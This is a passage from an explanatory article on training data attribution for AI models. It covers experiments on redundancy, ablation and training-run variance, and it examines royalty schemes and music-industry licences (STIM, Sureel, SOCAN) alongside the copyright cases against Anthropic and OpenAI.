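Attribution to groups avoids some of these choices. If one publisher owns both A and B, removing everything it owns has an effect of 1, and nobody has to divide the credit between the pages. But if the publisher splits into two companies with a page each, each company's leave-one-out effect drops to 0, although the model hasn't changed. When pages belong to different owners, a group test can show that the answer depended on them collectively, but not how to divide the credit.

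Finding the right group is difficult too. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, so most methods score documents one at a time and take those with the highest scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores a whole set of documents by how much more uncertain the model would become about a query without them. This favours varied sets over collections of near-copies. The method replaces the neural network with a simpler statistical model to make the calculation feasible.

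### Finding fifty documents that state one fact

Redundancy also makes the documents behind an answer harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured this by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. The facts appeared nowhere else, so the researchers knew which documents had taught the model each fact. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with *N* documents, they counted how many of those documents each attribution method ranked in its top *N*.

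With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. When the researchers added documents that were worded like the test questions but gave irrelevant information, TRAK found almost none of the relevant documents. BM25, the keyword search, did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

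Much of the failure came from the way the methods calculate their scores. In place of the usual loss of −log *p* on the correct token, Yu and colleagues tried the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The two gradients are related by

∇(usual loss) = (1 − *p*) · ∇(negative log-odds)

If the model gives a token a probability of 99%, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the alternative. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute very little, and averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further. A model probably also assigns a fact higher probability as it trains on more documents about it, which would explain some of the decline.

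Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and used only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, these two changes raised the share of relevant documents that simple gradient similarity found from 1% to 100%. On average across all their settings, the changes improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. They also tested the alternative loss on an existing collection of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. At the largest number of documents removed, removing those TRAK ranked highest under the alternative loss lowered the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% under the old loss.

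Redundancy is therefore less of an obstacle to finding a fact's sources than earlier results suggested, at least for one-word answers that a model learned in fine-tuning. It is still an obstacle to singling out one source, because an ideal method would return all 50 documents, and the model could have learned the fact with any one of them missing.

### Images that depend on no single source

Dai and Gifford's *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) provides the most direct evidence that individual sources matter less in larger training sets. They studied diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They trained an ensemble of models on different but overlapping parts of the data and averaged the models' predictions. This let them remove a source without retraining, by dropping every model that had trained on it and generating the image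 again from the same noise.

The design has to remove one source without removing any other. With four models, for instance, each source could go to a different pair, which allows six sources. Dropping models 1 and 2 removes only the source that went to both, because each of the other five went to at least one of models 3 and 4. Most of the ensembles had 22 models, each trained on about half the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 models out of 22, so a fairly small ensemble can handle many sources.

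For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any single source could cause. Across 23 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average largest change shrank as the training set grew. Extrapolating to 100 million images, about 600 times their largest training set, they predicted changes too small to notice.

Dai and Gifford also found images they call unattributable, because for every source, a version of the ensemble trained without it still produces the same image. An ensemble trained on black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits produced 3,731 images, and 14 of them stayed the same in every pixel whichever source was removed. Each source was a random batch of about 316 digits. However, only two of the ensemble's 20 models were trained on each batch, so removing one altered the ensemble much less than in the other experiments.

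As a check, Dai and Gifford retrained a model without each of 384 images in turn. The images whose removal mattered most were also among those that looked most like the output about as often with retraining as with their own method. This suggests that the two methods behave similarly overall, but not that they agree about any particular image. These results also come from small image models and from removing one source at a time. An output that depends on no single source may still depend heavily on a group of them. When Dai and Gifford removed a whole class, such as every picture of one digit, both the ensemble and retrained models usually produced fewer images of that class.

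Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) went further by replacing the entire training set. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, they trained diffusion models on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 small photographs of faces. Starting from the same noise, the models produced similar faces, closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs. Much of this similarity followed from simple statistics that the two sets shared, namely the average image and the way pixels vary together. When the researchers divided the photographs so that these statistics differed, the models' outputs were much less similar.

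The agreement between models also has limits. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) describes two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs of celebrities. The models generated similar images from pure noise, but their results diverged when they cleaned up images with only a little noise. The particular training photographs therefore still seem to affect fine detail.

These experiments suggest that similar photographs could largely have replaced any one photographer's work. But a model that had never trained on any faces could hardly draw one. Nobody seems to have worked out in this way what a large language model would produce without each of its sources in turn. Many short factual answers would probably be unattributable, because a small shift in probabilities seldom changes the most probable word.

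### Differences between training runs

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the same data can produce different models. Let *f* be a model's loss on some output after training on an altered dataset, and let f̂ be an attribution method's prediction of it. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

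Here E is the average over training runs. The first part is the error in predicting the average result, which a better method can reduce. The second part is the variation between runs, which no choice of data can explain. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a method predicts 2.05. The two parts are 0.0025 and 0.01, so variation between runs accounts for 80% of the error.

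This is weaker support than it appears for the premise that some behaviour has no cause in the data, because a deployed model is the result of one run that has already happened. If researchers fix all the random choices and change the data, any difference in the result comes from that change. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution, and MAGIC does it accurately when few examples are removed. Removing an example can also shift later ones into different batches. Dai and Gifford prevented this in their retraining check by replacing the removed example with a black image.

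*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the distribution of models that training might produce when the data includes an example with the distribution when it doesn't. The comparison can use the average, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

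Suppose that with a certain document in the training data, every run produces a model that answers 10% of dangerous requests. Without the document, half the runs produce a model that answers none, and half produce one that answers 20%. The document doesn't change the average, but it matters to a developer who will release only one model. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but greatly increased the uncertainty.

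One argument is that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". If removing a document changes the average loss by 0.001 and that loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes 800 independent runs with the document and 800 without it to reduce the standard error to half the effect. Failing to find the effect in a few runs would be very weak evidence that it is absent.

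A claim that a document caused something a deployed model wrote is about that one model, so it needs single-model attribution rather than an average over training runs. Suppose 30% of training runs with a document produce a model that makes a certain false statement, and 20% of runs without it do. If including the document never prevents the statement, then of every 30 models that make it after training with the document, 20 would have made it anyway, and the document made the difference for 10. But removing the document might also change which runs produce the statement, and then the document could have made the difference for all 30. The averages are therefore compatible with the document having made the difference for anywhere from a third to all of these models.

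Training can respond erratically to tiny changes, so in a single model, removing even an irrelevant document might alter the output. The strongest case would show that removing the document changes the output when the random choices in training are held fixed, and that it tends to have the same effect in other runs, which would tie the effect to the document's content. If the developer kept no record of the random choices, only the average and distribution of the effect across runs are available. Those are the right measures for someone deciding whether to use a dataset in a future model.

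Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so attribution can explain why an answer was probable, but not why the chatbot gave it on one occasion and a different answer on the next.

### Resemblance and influence

OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches without using the model's weights, so it can't show whether the matching documents affected the response. A common phrase may match thousands of documents that the model didn't need to produce it. A document can also affect an output without sharing a phrase with it, as some sentences did in the October 2026 experiment on grammar.

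Retraining tests on images show how far resemblance and influence can differ. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) generated 110 images with a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. They used several methods to choose the photographs most responsible for each image, removed those photographs and retrained the model from scratch. A larger rise in the retrained model's loss on the generated image meant that the method had chosen better. The table gives this rise in thousandths.

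| How the removed photographs were chosen | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similar pixels | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Similar content, according to the image-recognition network DINO | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Unlearning the generated image | 5.6 | 9.8 |

The last method is the researchers' own. It makes the model worse at producing the generated image, then checks which training photographs the model also becomes worse at producing.

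Removing photographs with similar pixels was hardly better than removing photographs at random. But resemblance in content was a fairly good guide, and beat TRAK when the researchers removed 4,000 photographs. Resemblance can therefore be evidence of influence if it captures features that the model also uses. The smallest removal was 0.4% of the data, so the test can't show that any single photograph mattered. Dai and Gifford examined single images, using an ensemble trained on 8,192 digits. They found training images very close to the generated ones, but removing them made no visible difference.

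Some researchers defend resemblance as a form of attribution in its own right. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that doesn't use the model, and so gives the same scores for every model trained on the same dataset. The paper argues that this matches the ordinary idea that some pictures are more responsible for an image than others, whatever the mechanism. Such scores may be a reasonable basis for acknowledging sources, but they would stay the same after any fine-tuning or unlearning, so they can't show whether a model still depends on a work.

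### How much of a score belongs to one output

Even a score based on the model's gradients may say little about a particular output, because some training examples score highly for almost everything a model produces. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, studied this in four music models, which they fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second segments of music. They split each segment's score for an output into three levels:

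score = average over all outputs + extra shared by a group of similar outputs + remainder for this output

If a segment scores 10 for one song, averages 7 over the songs in that song's group and averages 4 over all songs, its score splits into 4 for songs in general, 3 for the group and 3 for the particular song. Paying by the full score would partly reward the segment's general usefulness to the model.

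The size of each part depended heavily on the method. The part common to all outputs accounted for 1% to 65% of the variation in scores, and the group part for 3% to 24%. Both were larger than expected by chance in every case. The groups came from patterns in the scores and matched genres poorly. Two outputs in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, so musicians might not recognise the styles they were being credited for.

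Han and colleagues then tested two attribution methods by removing the 3,000 highest-scoring segments at each level and fine-tuning the models again. Removing the highest-scoring segments for a prompt made the outputs for that prompt less probable, relative both to other outputs in the same group and to removing random segments. This happened in all four models, but the average probability per token fell by only 0.3% to 2.3%, although the researchers had removed a tenth of the training data.

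### Where tracing works best

Tracing is most convincing when a model reproduces a long passage almost word for word, because a model is very unlikely to produce several hundred words of a novel unless some form of the text was in its training data. In the deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, very few completions remained under the strictest filters. Short or formulaic passages are much weaker evidence of influence.

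Redundancy matters less in this case. Removing one copy of the novel might change nothing, but its author can treat all the copies as a group because they contain the same work. Redundancy is still a problem in a licensing dispute about which copy the model learned from.

Rare facts are also easier to trace. If only one page gives the plumber's phone number and the model can't guess it, that page's leave-one-out effect and Shapley value are the same, and no rule for sharing credit is needed. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a small classifier whose training points form clusters. Only the point that is alone in its cluster has a leave-one-out effect above zero, and it has the highest Shapley value. The existing methods in Yu and colleagues' experiment also worked best with a single document per fact.

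Those documents came from recent fine-tuning, though. The low rates for phone numbers suggest that such outputs may be uncommon when the detail comes from pretraining.

Large, distinctive catalogues are the third promising case, because the combined effect of many works can exceed the variation between runs. If removing one work changes the loss by 0.001 and the effects simply add up, removing 100 such works changes it by 0.1. That is ten times the standard deviation in the earlier example, so a single retraining run might reveal it.

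The effects of individual works add up only if the works teach the model different things and the rest of the data can't replace them. A large library of ordinary portraits might make little difference to a model trained on plenty of other faces, while a catalogue in an unusual style is more likely to matter. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues also tested models that had received extra training on one or a few pictures, and searched for those pictures among 100,000 others. For artistic styles, their method found them much more reliably than a search for similar images did. A removal test on a whole catalogue still wouldn't show which of its works had mattered.

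## Royalties paid according to attribution scores

Tracing works well only in special cases, but a royalty scheme has to quantify every owner's contribution to every output that earns money. Researchers have proposed two main ways to do this. Collecting societies, which license their members' music and pass on the income, have also begun to include attribution in their licences. Most of this work concerns music, where societies already divide income from radio and streaming among very many owners.

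### Paying the works with the highest scores

YouTube's Content ID software recognises songs in uploaded videos and sends revenue from those videos to the songs' owners. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI-generated music. A generated song usually contains no recording that software could recognise, so the system scores each training piece by its leave-one-out effect on the log-probability of the generated piece, estimated with TRAK or LoGra. The models in the paper write music one event (such as a note) at a time, so the scores for single events add up to the score for a passage. A platform could therefore price a short extract as well as a whole song.

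For each output, the platform would pay the owners of the *K* training pieces with the highest scores. Suppose an output earns $1 for the owners, *K* is 3 and the top scores are 6, 3 and 1. Equal shares give each owner 33 cents. Shares proportional to the scores give 60, 30 and 10 cents. Weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for first, second and third place give 55, 27 and 18 cents.

Deng and colleagues simulated the three rules with 500 outputs from a model trained on 28,000 pieces of pop music. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every piece earns the same and close to 1 if a few pieces earn everything. The last column of the table, calculated for comparison, shows the inequality that would result from paying *K* randomly chosen pieces equally for each output.

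| Pieces paid per output | Equal shares | Proportional to score | Weighted by rank | Random pieces, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

They conclude that a platform can adjust *K* and the payment rule to make incomes more or less equal. But much of the inequality comes from the small number of outputs. With one payment per output, at most 500 of the 28,000 pieces can earn anything, however good the scores are. The results could be quite different across millions of outputs. The simulation also treats each piece separately, whereas one company may own thousands of them.

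### Dividing revenue by Shapley value

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* proposes giving each owner a share based on its Shapley value. For an output *x* and a group of owners *S*, the group's value is

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

where p_S(x) is the probability of *x* under a model trained on the group's data, and p_∅(x) is its probability under a baseline model, such as one trained only on public-domain data. If φᵢ is owner *i*'s Shapley value, the owner receives

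share of *i* = max(φᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(φⱼ, 0)

Suppose owner A's catalogue alone is worth 6, owner B's alone is worth 4, and the two together are worth 8 because they overlap. A adds 6 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. B adds 4 or 2, so its value is 3. A gets 62.5 cents of each dollar paid to owners, and B gets 37.5 cents.

An exact calculation needs a model for every possible group of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a million for twenty. The proposal therefore works best for a few large owners. Its experiments used four painters, four brands and five collections of text. A platform could calculate shares for a sample of outputs and apply the averages to all its revenue.

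The formula only divides whatever money the owners receive. When the researchers generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four brands in the scheme, the four brands received nearly equal shares. The researchers take this as a sign that the method does not unfairly favour any owner. But if a user had paid for those logos, the four brands would still have split the owners' share of the payment, even though their own logos had contributed little.

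Somebody therefore has to set the owners' total separately. The paper suggests treating the developer as another contributor, without whom the data are worth nothing. If nine owners' contributions simply add up, the developer's Shapley value is half the total. If any one of the nine owners' data would be enough, the developer gets 9/10, because it adds the full value unless it joins first. If all nine are essential, it gets 1/10. Under this rule, owners as a group would earn less when their works resemble one another.

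### Four ways to divide $100

Suppose a music service has $100 to divide among a songwriter with 10 songs, a band with 90 and a publisher with 900. Only one song in each catalogue influenced the service's outputs, and those three songs have true scores of 30, 20 and 50 respectively. An attribution method gives every other song a score of +0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability, instead of zero. The service sets negative scores to zero and adds up the rest in each catalogue.

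| Owner | Equal pool | By number of songs | By true influence | By measured influence, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter | $33.33 | $1.00 | $30.00 | $20.32 |
| Band | $33.33 | $9.00 | $20.00 | $16.32 |
| Publisher | $33.33 | $90.00 | $50.00 | $63.36 |

An error of 0.1 is tiny compared with the songwriter's score of 30, but it costs the songwriter almost $10. Removing the negative scores leaves each irrelevant song with an average of 0.05 points, and the publisher has 899 of them. The noise therefore makes payments depend more on how many songs each owner has. Adding up each owner's scores before removing negative totals would cancel most of these errors, so the order of these steps can matter as much as the attribution method.

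Errors on the influential songs instead shift money between their owners. If the method gives the songwriter 20 and the band 30, the two swap payments. Random errors even out over many months, but a method that consistently underrates one owner's music would underpay that owner every time.

### Fixed fees when the scores are noisy

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out how much of an owner's pay should depend on such scores. In their model, a music platform pays each owner

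payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × measured contribution × revenue

The contribution is that of an owner's whole catalogue, because owners usually license their music that way. The best royalty rate depends on how well the measured contribution tracks the true one:

informativeness = covariance(measured, true) / variance(measured)

If the errors are random and average zero, this is 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for pure noise. Owners dislike unpredictable income, so a noisy royalty is worth less to them than a fixed fee with the same average. The model balances this cost against the benefit of paying people according to what they contributed, and the result is

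royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

with the rate limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose risk aversion is 2. When the real variation in contributions is only a twentieth as large as the noise, informativeness is about 0.05 and the royalty rate is 2.4%. When variation and noise are equal, the rate is 25%, and with perfect measurement it is 50%. The fixed fee makes up the rest of what the owner requires.

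In this model, a platform that cared only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, because if it paid a royalty it would have to compensate owners for the risk. The case for royalties therefore rests on a judgement that payments should follow contributions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how informative current attribution methods are. They fine-tuned an audio model on 22 artists' catalogues, retrained it without each catalogue in turn, and compared the effects on 200 outputs with scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models. At most one catalogue, a set of 31 classical tracks, was measured precisely enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee, and only if its owner was relatively risk-tolerant. No catalogue was measured precisely enough in a second test, which used written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists. Closing half the gap between current and perfect attribution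 would require the audio signal to be 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

They also found that methods can match the true ranking of outputs about equally well and still give scores on very different scales. EK-FAC and D-TRAK scores differed by a factor of about 1,000. A factor common to all the scores doesn't change payments when a platform divides a fixed pool in proportion to the scores, but it does when the platform multiplies each score by a royalty rate. Some catalogues also had positive scores under one method and negative scores under the other, which rescaling can't fix.

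Deng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their tests, scores from TRAK and LoGra had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 with the results of retraining, which they consider high enough to make royalties feasible. The two studies differ mostly in their standards for the scores. A correlation of 0.4 shows that the scores contain real information, but Zhang and colleagues also consider how large the errors are and how much they cost the people who receive the payments.

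Royalties are also attractive because they grow with the platform's revenue. But data owners could share in that growth without relying on noisy attribution scores if the platform set aside a percentage of its revenue and divided it among them by a fixed rule.

### The same tracks for unrelated outputs

If royalties follow attribution scores, the owners of training pieces that score highly for almost everything a model produces will collect part of nearly every payment. Han and colleagues found such pieces in the music models they studied. The size of the owners' part depends on the attribution method. The share of the variation in scores common to all outputs was at most 4.3% under versions of TRAK, but about 14% or more under TracIn.

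Han and colleagues found that the outputs' gradients share a common direction, and that training segments whose gradients point the same way score highly for every output. Researchers had often blamed these high scores on unusually large gradients. Rescaling all gradients to the same length should then have helped, but it made almost no difference.

The common scores partly reflect real influence, because removing the segments that scored highest made outputs in general less probable than removing random segments did. Paying the owners of those segments may therefore be reasonable, but it rewards their contribution to the model as a whole, which a platform could do without a separate calculation for each song.

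The problem may also be smaller in some systems. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, with one payment per output, the payments were almost exactly as unequal as if the recipients had been chosen at random, so the same pieces cannot have ranked first very often.

A platform that paid for resemblance instead of using gradients would reward different people. Deng and colleagues tested three computer measures of musical similarity, and none had a rank correlation above 0.07 with the results of retraining. Similarity and influence agreed only on the few most influential pieces. Listeners' ratings of 20 generated pieces followed a similar pattern. Removing training pieces that had high influence scores but sounded unlike the output made the output less probable, so a scheme based on resemblance would leave out some people whose work influenced the output.

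### Licences and products in the music industry

The Swedish collecting society STIM signed a licensing agreement with Songfox, a company that lets users generate compositions with AI. STIM called it the world's first such agreement with an AI music company (Desmarais, September 2025). An outside firm, Sureel, traces Songfox's outputs to existing works.

STIM divides payments for training equally among all works in the licence. Payments for generated music go to the works that influenced that music, according to an attribution provider such as Sureel. Where attribution is not reliable enough, STIM bases the division on how the service used the works in its training data. If Sureel's scores are no more precise than those in Zhang and colleagues' tests, this fallback could apply to most of the money.

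*STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, says that each output can be traced to the works that influenced it and that revenues are "auditable in real time". But STIM itself calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and initially asks for monthly analyses, partly to evaluate the technology. At first, the licence included only works whose songwriters and publishers STIM had asked individually. STIM has since announced that creators must approve each work before it enters an AI licence.

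*Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* gives some details of Sureel's method, drawn from a patent. Developers have to build the technology into the training process, where it learns "static attribution vectors" that help estimate each training example's percentage influence on an output. It therefore can't trace the outputs of models that companies such as Suno and Udio have already trained without it. The patent explains how the method is meant to work, but measuring the accuracy of its percentages would require comparing them with the results of retraining.

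In June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner says the technology creates "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into parts and tracing how models use them. This description leaves out how the tracing works and how often it is right. According to Music Week's *Warner Music Group to acquire Sureel AI*, Sureel will continue to serve the wider industry as a standalone platform, but a company that earns money from recordings and songs would own a system that determines how much those works earn. Zhang and colleagues argue that somebody other than the creators should control the scores, and the same reasoning applies to a record company. Competing labels would probably want an independent check.

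Sony's researchers have published their work on attribution, which makes it easier to assess. Their earlier method uses unlearning, as in the experiments on text-to-image models. In September 2026, Liu, Serrà and colleagues acknowledged in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* that this requires a separate round of fine-tuning for every output. They trained a small network to imitate the rankings of a gradient-based method, which reduced the computation per output by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 and kept most of the accuracy. A platform could then attribute an output in milliseconds.

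The published tests of the faster method used images, not music. Its scores would also need more work before they could be used for payments, because the small network learns only to rank the training examples, not how much each one contributed. The method it imitates also squares its estimates, so an example that makes an output less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely.

The Canadian collecting society SOCAN is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 it named Musical AI as an approved partner for attribution (SOCAN, 2026). Musical AI analyses generated music and reports influence separately for recordings and compositions, which often have different owners. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* describes the relationship as exploratory and says the project will examine whether attribution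 is accurate enough to support payments.

The first SOCAN pilot uses publicly available AI-generated music. If Musical AI has only the outputs and not the models, it can measure resemblance but cannot calculate influence from gradients or check its results by retraining. A useful pilot would include at least one model whose developer agrees to retrain it without certain catalogues.

### How developers and owners could shift the payments

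A scheme that pays by score gives the developer a reason to lower the scores. In *FU-AUTHOR* (November 2026), Keating, Torp and colleagues tested whether a developer could do this without changing the attribution system or the authors' data. They trained a very small language model, NanoGPT, on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts. They treated 15 books as works whose authors should be paid and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions. For each of 1,000 points in the model's outputs, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples.

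The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the paid books and in some versions also made it unlearn the free ones. The table shows how much of each dollar went to the authors, how often the model correctly predicted the next token in unseen parts of their books, and how often another language model could tell which book an output was meant to resemble.

| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Next token correct | Book identified |
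|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the paid books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning and mild unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

With stronger unlearning, the authors' share fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, and one author's payments under TRAK fell by 88.6%. But the outputs became easier to recognise as imitations of particular books.

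Keating and colleagues explain this by the size of the gradients, which also made well-learned facts hard to find in the experiments on invented facts. Fine-tuning shrinks the gradients of the paid books, which lowers their scores, while unlearning enlarges the gradients of the free books. Methods that give every gradient the same length might be less vulnerable, but Keating and colleagues tested only TRAK and LoGra.

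The largest reduction in payments came with a fall of almost 20 percentage points in the model's accuracy on the authors' text, a loss that a company would be unlikely to accept just to save on royalties. Making a model unlearn royalty-free data would also look odd to an auditor. Fine-tuning on the paid books is much more ordinary, but it reduced payments by only 7–9% and also lowered accuracy. The evidence that the model relied more on the paid books is indirect, because it comes from recognisable style rather than influence measured by retraining. Still, the authors' scores fell after extra training on their own books, which is the opposite of what a royalty scheme needs. Larger models might allow a better trade-off between savings and accuracy.

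A developer could also reduce payments without distorting the scores. Suppose an owner's jazz recordings have a large leave-one-out effect because the model was trained on no other jazz. If the developer adds a cheap catalogue that teaches the same style, the effect of removing the original recordings may fall almost to zero. The measurement would be correct, because the new catalogue would make up for their removal. With Shapley values, two interchangeable catalogues would each get half the credit, so the original owner would still lose half the payment.

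*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* warns that owners might raise their share by splitting their catalogues, padding them with AI-generated or public-domain images, or registering several copies. Zhang and colleagues add that owners who report their own scores can make them look steadier than they are without changing the average. Owners who dislike risk benefit from the steadier income, and no payment rule of the kind in their model can prevent this. A platform or independent body can remove the opportunity by computing the scores itself, though a platform has reasons to prefer low scores.

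### When the model changes

Attribution scores from one version of a model may not fit the next, so after each update a platform has to decide whether to keep paying the old percentages or measure again. Keeping the old percentages gives data owners a predictable income, but their pay gradually stops reflecting how much their data influences the model. Measuring again keeps the scores current, but owners' incomes can change whenever the developer adds data.

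STIM's *License for AI services* requires developers to get a new licence before they retrain a model in a new version or train it further. Owners therefore get another chance to negotiate, whether or not anyone can measure what remains of their music in the new weights. Because Sureel's technology learns its attribution vectors during training, a retrained model would presumably need new vectors.

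Contract wording about retraining and further training does not clearly cover a separate model, with new weights, trained on the old model's outputs. The new training data may contain no licensed songs, yet the new model may have learned a good deal from the licensed music indirectly. To pay for that, a scheme could trace each output of the new model to synthetic songs, and each synthetic song to original works. If each step identified the right source 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the chain would be right only 49% of the time. A contract that requires payment for any model trained on the outputs would be simpler, but somebody would still have to prove that the new model was trained on them.

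### Payments that need no influence score

Several other schemes, including levies, do not require estimates of influence. A levy is a compulsory charge, like those that many European countries put on recording devices to compensate for private copying. Legal scholars cited by Han and colleagues have proposed that AI providers make a general payment for training on copyrighted works, or pay a lump sum based on their revenue.

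| Scheme | What the payer needs to know | After a new model replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|
| One-off fee for training | Which works the developer used | Nothing more is due unless the contract covers new versions |
| Levy on AI services | The provider's revenue or sales | Payments continue while the provider sells the service |
| Share of revenue paid into a pool | Total revenue and a list of eligible works | Payments continue if the list carries over |
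| Record of works used for each output | Which works the user or the system supplied | Each new output gets its own record |

A one-off fee is simple and certain, but owners have to guess what their work will be worth. They gain nothing extra if the service does far better than expected, and lose nothing if it fails. A levy or a pool gives owners a share of that success, but needs a rule for dividing the money. In the $100 example, counting songs gives the publisher 90 times as much as the songwriter, while counting owners gives them the same amount. Neither rule measures contribution, and nor does the pool suggested in the European Parliament briefing. But under either rule, an owner can check the payment with simple arithmetic.

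Unlike a voluntary pool, a levy can reach developers who never sign a licence. But owners usually lose the right to refuse under a levy, which conflicts with SOCAN and STIM's position that creators should choose whether to take part.

Besides STIM, the German collecting society GEMA has proposed a two-part licence. GEMA's *Two components* argues that payment should reflect both the training of a system and the value its outputs generate in the market. A society can charge a percentage of revenue for those outputs without knowing which songs influenced them.

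Recording the works used at generation time identifies the songs somebody supplied for an output, rather than the songs that shaped the model. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) described a system that does this, built by their company, Neutune. Its generator, MixAudio, accepts only audio prompts. For each new instrumental part, the user supplies a short recording as a guide to its sound and, when adding to an existing track, the music it should fit. The system records every input.

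A record of inputs proves that the system received a song, but not that the song affected the output. Kim and colleagues therefore swapped one input at a time. When they replaced the guide recording, the generated part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 typical of a part and its own guide. When they replaced the surrounding music, the part's harmony followed the new music and its timbre hardly changed. The test required only one more generation, whereas properly testing the influence of a training song requires training another model.

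The generator might still copy a song from its training data that nobody supplied. Kim and colleagues used software to compare 994 generated parts with the training data, and listeners checked the 59 closest matches. They found one substantial reproduction of a work whose owner did not appear in the record. The listeners would not have heard any copies that the software missed. Independent researchers have not yet tested the system.

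Input records leave out what the model learned in training. MixAudio can follow a guide recording only because it has already learned from a large collection of licensed music, but the musicians in that collection earn nothing from the input record unless a user also chooses their work as an input. Kim and colleagues suggest treating payment for training separately. A service could, for instance, pay a share of revenue into a pool for every work in the training data, plus a royalty for each recorded input. The parties would still have to negotiate the split, but neither payment would depend on an estimate of influence. For chatbots, the closest equivalent to the input royalty is a royalty for each web page or book that the system retrieves while composing an answer. A novelist whose book was used only in training would still depend on the pool.

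## Legal duties attached to what a model has stored

The payment schemes so far rest on licences that developers sign or on levies that governments might introduce. Existing law can also impose duties on developers without their agreement. Some of these duties arise from copying a work to build the training set. Others arise only if the finished weights still contain a copy of the work or information about a person. An author who sues over the original copying has to show what the developer downloaded, but not that the model learned anything from it. If the claim is about a copy in the weights, the author has to show that the weights contain one.

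The settlement between the AI company Anthropic and a group of authors concerned the original copying of their books. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some uses without the owner's permission. The judge also ruled that the exception did not cover the library of books the company had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. A book qualified if it was in the downloaded files and met conditions such as registration with the Copyright Office, so nobody had to estimate what any model had learned from it.

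The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to delete, retrain or change any model, and it gave the authors no share of later income. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct and kept any claims over the models' output. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

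Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model contains works it was trained on, and they reached opposite results. In Munich, GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the Munich Regional Court granted an injunction, damages and a right to information, but dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the authors by attributing altered lyrics to them.

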